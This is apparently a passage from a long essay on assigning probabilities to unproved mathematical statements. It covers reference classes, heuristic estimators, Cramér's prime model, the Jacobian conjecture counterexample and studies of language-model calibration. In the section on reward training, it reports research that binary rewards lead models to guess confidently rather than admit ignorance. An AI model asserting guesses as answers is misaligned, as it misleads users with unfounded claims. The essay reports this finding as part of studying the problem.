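The friend's bet breaks even at a probability of 9.1%, so someone should accept it only after noticing that the number is odd. The bet looks better after testing each of the first 57 primes as a divisor, but testing the 58th shows that it loses.

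Each percentage in the table is correct for its class. But none of these classes is stochastic for a reasoner with time to run the next test, because that test can select numbers from the class that are all non-prime. Since each class also contains the next, the row to use depends on how much time the reasoner has.

Other classes don't fit into the table. For example, the set $\{2, 3, 5, 7, 7614829\}$ is very easy to recognise, and 80% of its members are prime.

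### Choosing between classes

One reply is to take the simplest class that survives testing, as the class-search algorithm of 2015 does. A program that recognises the set above has to contain the number 7614829 written out, so it is longer than one that checks for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5. However, program length depends on the programming language, and we could design a language with a one-letter command for any set we like. Changing the language changes all lengths by at most a constant, which makes no difference in the limit of an infinite sequence but can change which class we choose for a single number.

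Simplicity also doesn't settle cases where two natural classes overlap. The Fermat numbers are $F_n = 2^{2^n} + 1$. The first five, $F_0$ to $F_4$, are prime, and the next 28 are not. Someone who wants the probability that $F_{33}$ is prime, a number of about 2.6 billion digits, could use any of these figures:

- The record of the first 33 Fermat numbers gives 15%.
- The record since $F_5$ gives 0%.
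- Numbers of this size are prime about once in 6 billion.
- Any prime factor of $F_{33}$ must be larger than $2^{35}$. Allowing for this raises the chance to about 1 in 140 million.

Yuan mentions a probabilistic argument by Kent Boklan and John Conway that there are no more Fermat primes. Their argument develops the last kind of estimate, which uses known facts about the factors of Fermat numbers. The 15% figure gives tiny numbers such as 3 and 5 the same weight as larger ones, although tiny numbers are far more likely to be prime.

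Another reply is to let the classes compete through agents that trade or bid. This would work for number plates, because there are plenty of them. A trader who tests for divisibility by 3 and 5 would soon win money from one who always quotes 6%. But there is only one $F_{33}$, and the price of a bet on it would depend on how much money the traders started with and what they had earned on other questions.

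In the discussion below Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield objected that logical induction does little to explain what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture. He thinks much of this belief comes from analogy and context. For example, the mathematician John Morgan recalled that experts disagreed about whether the Poincaré conjecture was true until William Thurston made it part of a broader conjecture. Evidence for the broader conjecture then persuaded them of both, although that evidence had no direct bearing on Poincaré's.

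Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped develop logical induction, replied that a logical inductor learns an analogy if an efficient algorithm can write it as a list of paired sentences, and the sentences in each pair are usually both true or both false. Another commenter, Mike Shulman, doubted that many analogies take this form. The Poincaré example supports his doubt, because it has one conjecture and one generalisation rather than a list of similar pairs.

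### Coherence within a few sentences

In 2004, the philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed in *Reasoning with limited resources and assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements* that the laws of probability need hold only within a limited set of sentences. Within that set, the reasoner has to respect the logical connections they can recognise, but not every consequence of the axioms.

Suppose the set contains "7614829 is prime" and "3 divides 7614829". The reasoner knows that the number is odd and that the two sentences can't both be true, and gives them probabilities of 0.126 and 1/3. On finding that 3 doesn't divide the number, the reasoner should raise the first probability to

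$$\frac{0.126}{1 - 1/3} = 0.189,$$

which is the third figure in the table. Coherence doesn't force the probability to 0, because the set leaves out the sentence about 271 that would settle the question.

Gaifman's approach explains how to get from one row to the next, and it applies to a single number. But the starting probabilities of 0.126 and 1/3 are frequencies, and the reasoner could start from other numbers and still be coherent, as was also true of Hacking's proposal. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, models fair bets on unproved statements and accepts that some subjectivity is inherent in such probabilities.

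### Independence until further notice

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, get a starting number from the way a fact is defined. If a reasoner has probabilities for $A$ and $B$ but knows nothing about how they are related, the reasoner should provisionally use

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \approx P(A)\,P(B)$$

and revise this if a connection turns up.

One of their examples is a single fact with no obvious sequence. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into a string of 256 bits. Nobody knows whether it turns any 256-bit input into a string of 256 zeros. If we treat the output bits as unbiased and independent, each input has a chance of $2^{-256}$, and there are $2^{256}$ inputs, so the probability that at least one works is

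$$1 - \left(1 - 2^{-256}\right)^{2^{256}} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 63\%.$$

This calculation doesn't use the record of any other function.

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two reasons why such an estimate can be wrong, which are chance and the possibility that someone discovers a connection. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x + 2$ is prime" were independent, there would be about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs of twin primes up to $N$, and infinitely many overall with probability 1. The same reasoning gives infinitely many pairs of primes $x$ and $x + 1$, but one number in each pair is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair. The probability of 1 accounts only for chance. For twin primes, the known connections raise the estimated number by about 30%, and nobody has proved that there are no others.

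Smaller errors are common. If divisibility by different primes up to the square root of 7614829 were independent, 7.1% of numbers near 7614829 would be prime, but the true share is 6.3%.

Christiano and colleagues randomly sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They want an algorithm, which they call a *heuristic estimator*, that takes a statement and a set of arguments and returns a probability. It should have six properties, including that the estimate for a sum equals the sum of the estimates and that irrelevant arguments change nothing. They know of no algorithm with all six, so people still have to judge which connections matter. That judgment is hard for the same reason that choosing a reference class is.

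The Alignment Forum post *steelmanning heuristic arguments* objects that statistics and logic are entirely separate and that the programme tries to merge them. It also criticises the programme's use of twin primes. The objection has some force for the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes, which no count could confirm, but less for the predicted number of pairs up to a given size, which people can check.

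*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Kosoy's condition on errors is similar, but it averages over random questions, whereas a heuristic estimator has to estimate individual quantities.

The method has had a clear success with neural networks that have random weights and whose layers alternate between weighted sums and a simple nonlinear function. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of one particular network over random inputs. The usual approach is to run the network on many inputs and average the outputs.

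Wu and colleagues calculate means, correlations and higher-order *cumulants*, which are zero between independent quantities, and carry these from layer to layer without running the network. They treat most cumulants above a chosen order as zero. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this method beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. However, their theorems limit the average error over the random choice of weights, so they support an estimate for one network only to the extent that the network is a typical draw.

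### Missing structure

Probability estimates can fail, as they do for Fermat's last theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. For $n = 4$, Christiano and colleagues start with a 2.8% chance of a solution. Four corrections change this to 2.3%, 1.4%, 1.7% and then 2.2%, and checking a modest number of small cases would lower it to about 0.01%. For $n = 3$, the expected number of solutions grows very slowly but without limit, so the estimated probability of a solution is 1. About three solutions should appear among numbers up to a million, but a search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time.

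The actual reason is an identity that turns any solution for cubes into a larger one. Mathematicians proved that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. This takes the probability from 1 to 0. Christiano and colleagues consider such a drastic revision unusual. In 1769 Euler conjectured that $a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4$ has no solutions either, but the presumption of independence predicts infinitely many, spaced very far apart. Noam Elkies disproved Euler's conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution is

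$$95800^4 + 217519^4 + 414560^4 = 422481^4.$$

In 1936 Harald Cramér modeled the primes as a random set that includes each large number $n$ with probability $1/\ln n$, independently of the rest. If nearly all sets generated this way have some property, the primes probably have it too. Pintz recalls in *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's probabilistic model for primes* that mathematicians trusted the model for 50 years when they applied it to suitable problems.

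In 1985 Helmut Maier showed that Cramér's model fails for short intervals, such as those from $x$ to $x + (\ln x)^3$. In the model, the ratio of the number of primes in such an interval to $(\ln x)^2$ approaches 1 as $x$ grows. The actual number of primes exceeds $(\ln x)^2$ by at least some fixed percentage in infinitely many of these intervals, and falls short by at least some fixed percentage in infinitely many others.

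William Banks, Kevin Ford and Terence Tao explain the failure in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (2019). Cramér's set contains multiples of 2, 3, 5 and other small primes as often as it contains other numbers, but no larger prime is a multiple of a small one. Just after a multiple of the product of many small primes, the number of integers with no small prime factor can differ noticeably from the average. Andrew Granville's model, which first removes the multiples of small primes, reproduces Maier's result. Ruling out small factors also leads to a better class in the first rows of the number-plate table.

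Pintz found a second conflict between Cramér's model and the real primes, and this one affects essentially every model of this type that uses independent random choices. Researchers still use it as a first approximation. *Faster enumeration of primes* (2026) starts from Cramér's model, noting that the deviations in Maier's proof are extremely small, and then considers corrections for small primes.

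### Finite objects with no simple explanation

In *algorithmic statistics*, a single finite string is stochastic if it has a simple explanation, meaning a simple probability distribution that could plausibly have produced it. Milovanov and Vereshchagin (2017), in *Stochasticity in Algorithmic Statistics for Polynomial Time*, give the example of an $n$-bit number that is a perfect square and has no other special features. It could plausibly be a random draw from the $n$-bit squares, but not from all $n$-bit numbers, because being a square is easy to check and very rare among them.

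More exactly, they call a distribution $\mu$ *acceptable* for a string $x$ if

$$\mu(T) \ge \varepsilon$$

for every set $T$ that contains $x$ and that some program of fewer than $\alpha$ bits can recognise within $t$ steps. The limit on length rules out the property "equal to $x$", which would otherwise discredit almost every explanation.

There are fewer than $2^\alpha$ such programs, and each can discredit $\mu$ only for a set of strings with probability below $\varepsilon$. So if $x$ comes from $\mu$, the chance that $\mu$ is unacceptable for it is below $2^\alpha \varepsilon$. With $\alpha = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 2^{-40}$, this is less than one in a million.

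This helps decide whether to estimate the Liouville function at $10^{100}$ from all 333-bit numbers or only from the squares, a choice that computational indistinguishability does not settle. $10^{100}$ is a square, and fewer than one 333-bit number in $10^{50}$ is. A random draw from all 333-bit numbers is therefore not an acceptable explanation of $10^{100}$, and the reasoner should not use all 333-bit numbers as the reference class.

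The definition doesn't settle which class to use for the number plate. About 27% of numbers are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so this property is much too common to count against treating the plate's number as a random draw from all seven-digit numbers. Both the class that gives 6% and the class that gives 24% therefore remain acceptable.

A stricter standard allows longer programs, but the longer a program is, the rarer the property it recognises must be. Milovanov and Vereshchagin call a distribution that meets this standard *plausible*. If a pseudorandom generator turns an $n$-bit seed into a $2n$-bit string, then $2n$ fair coin tosses are an acceptable explanation for almost every output. But they are not a plausible one, because a program of about $n$ bits that contains the seed can single out the output, which has probability $2^{-2n}$ under fair coin tosses.

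Some strings have no simple acceptable explanation if an assumption about exponential-time computation is true. The assumption follows from $NE \neq RE$, which means roughly that some problems have answers that can be checked in exponential time, but no algorithm with coin tosses can solve them in exponential time. The proof uses an *elusive set*, whose members are easy to recognise but hard to produce. For every $c$, there are infinitely many lengths $n$ at which the set has a member but no program of at most $c \log n$ bits, running for at most $n^c$ steps with coin tosses, produces one with probability $n^{-c}$ or more. Belonging to the set is therefore an easily checked property that rules out every simple distribution as an acceptable explanation for a member of any such length.

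For such a string, every simple reference class is demonstrably wrong. Proving this without any assumption would also prove $P \neq PSPACE$.

### Before the Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps $F$ that turn $n$ complex numbers into $n$ others by polynomial formulas. The *Jacobian* of $F$ is the determinant of its partial derivatives, and wherever it is nonzero, $F$ is invertible nearby. The conjecture says that if the Jacobian is a nonzero constant, $F$ has a polynomial inverse that works everywhere. On July 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three variables, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable. With $u = 1 + xy$, the map is

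$$F(x,y,z) = \bigl(u^3z + y^2u(3u+1),\;\; y + 3xu^2z + 3xy^2(3u+1),\;\; 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z\bigr).$$

In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used the proof assistant Isabelle to check a polynomial map that contradicts the conjecture. The map has a Jacobian determinant of $-2$ everywhere but sends the three points $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ to the same point.

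Someone estimating the probability of the three-variable case in June 2026 had no obvious sequence to use. One candidate is the sequence of statements that the conjecture holds for three-variable maps of degree at most 1, at most 2, at most 3 and so on. Mathematicians had proved the first two and refuted none, so the record favored the conjecture. But the counterexample has degree 7, so every statement from the seventh on is false, and the limiting frequency of truths is 0. Another candidate is the record of old conjectures in algebra, but the frequency would depend on which conjectures were included. Logical induction would have given a probability, but its guarantees allow any probability on any given day.

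Kosoy's estimators require a distribution over questions, and the Jacobian conjecture did not come with one. Algorithmic statistics is a way to assess explanations of a given object, so it could not be applied until someone found the counterexample.

The presumption of independence would have strongly supported the conjecture. A three-variable map of degree 7 has 360 coefficients. Its Jacobian can have degree 18 and is constant only if 1,329 of its coefficients are zero. If these conditions were unrelated, we would not expect a solution. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao counts the conditions and coefficients slightly differently, but also concludes that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find this map. Higher degrees don't help, because for large $d$ there are about $4.5d^3$ conditions and only $0.5d^3$ coefficients. The argument is crude, though,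 because it would also lead us not to expect simple invertible maps such as $(x + y^7, y, z)$, whose Jacobian is 1.

The conditions turned out to be related. Tao describes a construction that starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, any of which could have been the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. But if the linear polynomial and the quadratic share no root, the original linear factor can still be identified after a small change in the cubic. The map from pairs to cubics is therefore invertible locally but not globally. With suitable restrictions, the set of pairs becomes equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this step. Hidden structure produced a solution here that the presumption of independence made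 very unlikely, whereas in the case of cubes it ruled out solutions that the presumption predicted.

Gaifman's requirement of coherence would have exposed one fault in the count. In two variables there are about $2d^2$ conditions and $d^2$ coefficients, a ratio of 2 compared with 9 in three variables, so a counterexample looks more likely in two variables than in three. But adding a third variable that the map leaves unchanged turns any two-variable counterexample into a three-variable one, so the conjecture can't be more probable in three variables than in two. A reasoner who noticed this would have to change at least one of the two estimates, but coherence doesn't determine which one or by how much. The two-variable case was still open in July 2026.

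## 2022 to 2026: language models and uncomputed facts

If asked, a large language model will give a probability for the Jacobian conjecture or any other mathematical statement. These models learn by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. This training pushes some of their probabilities towards real frequencies, although nobody designed the models to meet a criterion for uncomputed facts. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that the probabilities large models give to the options of a multiple-choice question often match how frequently those options are right.

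### Why training can produce calibration

Training lowers a *loss*, which is a penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. A loss is *proper* if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty, as it does for the Brier score. Suppose a model gives its answer 70% on each of 1,000 questions and is right on 600 of them. Its Brier score on these questions is 0.25, and changing every 70% to 60% would lower it to 0.24. If no change of this kind can lower a model's loss, the model is calibrated.

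Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, made this exact. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that a model gives for question $x$, let $y$ be 1 or 0 according to the outcome, and let $\ell$ be a loss for which the true probability is the only best statement. Then $f$ is perfectly calibrated exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(y, f(x))\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(y, \kappa(f(x)))\bigr]$$

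for every function $\kappa$ that replaces each stated probability with another. The model may still be far less accurate than the best possible one.

No real network will pass this test for every $\kappa$, so Błasiok and colleagues also consider a version limited to smooth changes, which a few extra layers of a network can compute. If no smooth change lowers the squared loss by more than 0.0001, the correlation between the model's errors and any smooth function of its stated probability is at most 0.01. They suggest that well-trained networks are often calibrated because training has already made these easy improvements.

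Simpler models can miss corrections that would lower their loss. Logistic regression, for example, fits a single S-shaped curve to the data. Suppose half the data are ones, spread evenly between $-1$ and 3, and half are zeros, spread evenly between $-3$ and 1. At 0.75, ones and zeros are equally common, so the right probability is one half, but the S-curve with the lowest loss gives about 75%. Changing this prediction to 50% would lower the loss, but no curve of that shape can do so without making its predictions worse elsewhere.

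Each function $\kappa$ corresponds to a selection rule that uses only the stated probability. For example, changing 70% to 60% helps only if the frequency of right answers among questions with a stated probability of 70% is not 70%. Calibration therefore protects only against rules of this kind, whereas the rules in the definition of stochasticity can use a term's position and all the earlier terms.

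A second theorem allows rules that depend on the question. In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023), Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues consider every group of questions that a network with $k$ nodes can pick out. If a larger network's predictions are biased for one of these groups, attaching the smaller network that picks it out corrects some of the bias and lowers the loss. The lowest loss that networks of a given size can reach is between 0 and 1, so it can't keep falling noticeably as the size grows. So for all but a limited number of sizes, a network with the lowest possible loss is multicalibrated for all these groups. With $k = 1{,}000$ and a tolerance of 0.01, at most about 10 million sizes are exceptions, or 1% of all sizes up to a billion nodes.

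This is the closest known link between ordinary training and a set of selection rules, but like Kosoy's condition it guarantees little about rare groups. With a tolerance of 0.01, the gap can be any size on a hundredth of the questions. The theorem also assumes that training finds a network with almost the lowest possible loss, which nobody has proved for the methods that developers use.

### Answers without time to compute

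Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the argument from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. They asked a model the same question 50 times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers are "Paris" in some wording, the confidence is 70%.

To lower this confidence to 60%, a model would have to make every wording of "Paris" less likely, starting with the first word it writes. It can do this only if it can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected models to be calibrated only where this prediction is easy.

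They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones.

The mathematics results are about uncomputed facts. A school word problem has a fixed answer, which a model can often find by writing out the steps, but a one-word reply leaves no room for them. Under this limit, the base models' probabilities matched the frequencies.

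Base models answered better when they wrote out their reasoning first, but they were no longer calibrated. On the school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even when well under 100% of the attempts agreed on it. If 30 of 50 attempts give 12 and the rest give various wrong numbers, the measured confidence is 60%, although 12 is almost certainly right. The model can't predict its answers before it has done the reasoning, so training has no easy way to correct the confidence. To check this explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small additions to 5 models to predict the models' answers directly from the question. Calibration was good where these predictions were good.

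### What a reward for right answers does

After learning to predict text, most models go through further training that rewards good answers, and the usual reward is not a proper loss. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that if a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, guessing scores better on average than "I don't know", however small the chance of being right. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance.

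They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With $t = 0.9$, the deduction is 9 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would then score $0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$ point on average by answering, so it should decline.

One of their examples is an uncomputed fact from cryptography. Suppose a model learns from text in which each question shows an encrypted message and each answer gives the original. If there are a million possible messages and the model can't break the encryption, it should give each message a probability of one in a million. But a calibrated model that imitates this text will also name a message, almost always the wrong one. Its probabilities are justified, but it is wrong to assert a random draw from them as the answer.

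Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put a proper loss back into the reward. Their model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and receives

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They note that once the model has answered, $c$ is already fixed, but a predictor with limited computing power can still be uncertain about it. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence is $q = p$, and the expected reward is then $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the likeliest answer and reporting its true chance.

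Not every proper loss works here. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average. An answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0, so the model would score higher by giving the wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 15,000 mathematics problems. To measure *calibration error*, they sorted the answers into bands by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

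| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | Calibration error, mathematics | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Reward for right answers | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Reward $R$ | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Reward $R$, after studying 500 examples | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The error of 0.26 is about what a model would get if it always gave its answers a probability of 1. The base model's error of 0.39 is for probabilities that the model writes down, while the results of Nakkiran and colleagues are for probabilities based on how often its answers agree. These results don't contradict each other, because a model's probabilities can be good in one form and bad in the other.

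Even with the new reward, the model's confidences in conflicting answers to unfamiliar questions often added up to more than 1, which is incoherent. A bettor who gave 70% to each of two conflicting answers would pay $1.40 for a pair of tickets that together pay at most $1, a guaranteed loss known as a Dutch book.

### Forecasts on open conjectures

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, using research mathematics. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. They excluded 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model's forecasts for the other 87 implied about 54 successes, but it settled 9 in three weeks.

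| Stated chance | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The forecasts' Brier score was 0.351. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and always answering 10% would have scored 0.093. The model chose conjectures for which its forecasts were high, but a calibrated forecaster would stay calibrated on questions selected this way. The forecasts did contain some information, since about 71% of the time a conjecture that the model settled had a higher forecast than one it didn't.

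These are forecasts of the model's success, not of whether each conjecture is true. A model could assign a probability close to 1 to a conjecture being true and still have little chance of proving it.

More reasoning doesn't reliably make a language model's stated confidence more accurate. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares models' confidence before and after they solve a problem. On logic problems, the calibration error of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 after, and its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well.

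### Biases that cancel out

Most of these experiments average over a whole benchmark, so overconfidence on geometry questions, for example, can cancel out underconfidence on algebra questions.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, search for such groups without specifying them in advance. They train a network to place questions with similar errors close together, then average the errors in each neighbourhood. They tested the method on artificial data with three clusters, one overconfident, one underconfident and one accurate. Calibration looked nearly perfect overall, but the method's estimates of the hidden biases had a correlation of 0.95 with the true values.

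They then applied it to 12 language models on four benchmarks. Biases often varied with the question, though some models had much the same bias throughout. Where the biases varied most, correcting each neighbourhood separately worked better than the usual methods, which make the same adjustment to all answers with the same stated confidence.

This is strong evidence that average calibration is too weak a standard. It doesn't show that the models could have found these groups themselves, because the search used a separate network and a record of right and wrong answers. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) comes closer to using only the reasoner's own resources. It corrects the confidence of models that grade other models' work, and limits the bias on any group whose errors can be recovered from the grading model's internal representation of the question.

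### A test with hashes and prime factors

A direct test of the criterion would use facts that the model can't compute but the tester can. Standard arithmetic problems are unsuitable because the strongest models may make too few mistakes on them, as *DirEAG* (2026) notes. Repeated hashing is better because the tester can make the computation as long as necessary. The tester draws a random string, applies the scrambling function SHA-256 a million times in a row, and asks the model for the probability that the first bit of the result is 1. A laptop can find the bit in about a second, but a model without tools would have to write out a million hashes, each with 64 rounds of arithmetic.

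This is also a question about what a program will output. Studies of code often address other questions. For example, *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) is about which parts of a model's own program will need repair.

Digits of pi would work too, if they were far enough along that the model couldn't have memorised them from its training text. Peter Trueb has computed more than 22 trillion decimal digits, and *Digits of pi* (2025) reports that the frequency of each digit was within two standard deviations of one tenth.

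However, a model that always answers one half would pass the hash test, so the test also needs questions that can be answered by a shortcut. The Liouville function $\lambda$ is $+1$ if a number has an even number of prime factors, counted with repetition, and $-1$ if it has an odd number. It is therefore always $+1$ on perfect squares, and it changes sign when the number doubles. The tester could ask for the probability that $\lambda$ is $+1$ at random 40-digit numbers, where one half is a sensible answer for a model that can't factor them, and mix in some squares and some numbers $2N$ after revealing $\lambda(N)$. A model that also answers one half for the squares and doubled numbers has missed answers it could have worked out.

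For each subset picked by a selection rule, the tester would then compare the average stated probability with the fraction of statements that are true. A rule that computes the hashes would select only bits equal to 1, but this would show only that the tester has a faster computer. A fair rule is one the model can apply itself, which the tester can check by asking the model whether each question satisfies the rule, with the same limit on the length of its reasoning.

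If 1,000 rules are fixed in advance and each selects 10,000 independently drawn questions, the risk that any measured gap is wrong by more than 0.05 is less than 1%. A rule that selects a tenth of the questions would need about 100,000 questions in total. The tester could also look for rules that nobody had thought of by training a second network on half of the questions to predict the model's errors, then checking the groups it finds on the other half. A large gap under a fair rule would be strong evidence that the model's probabilities fail the criterion.
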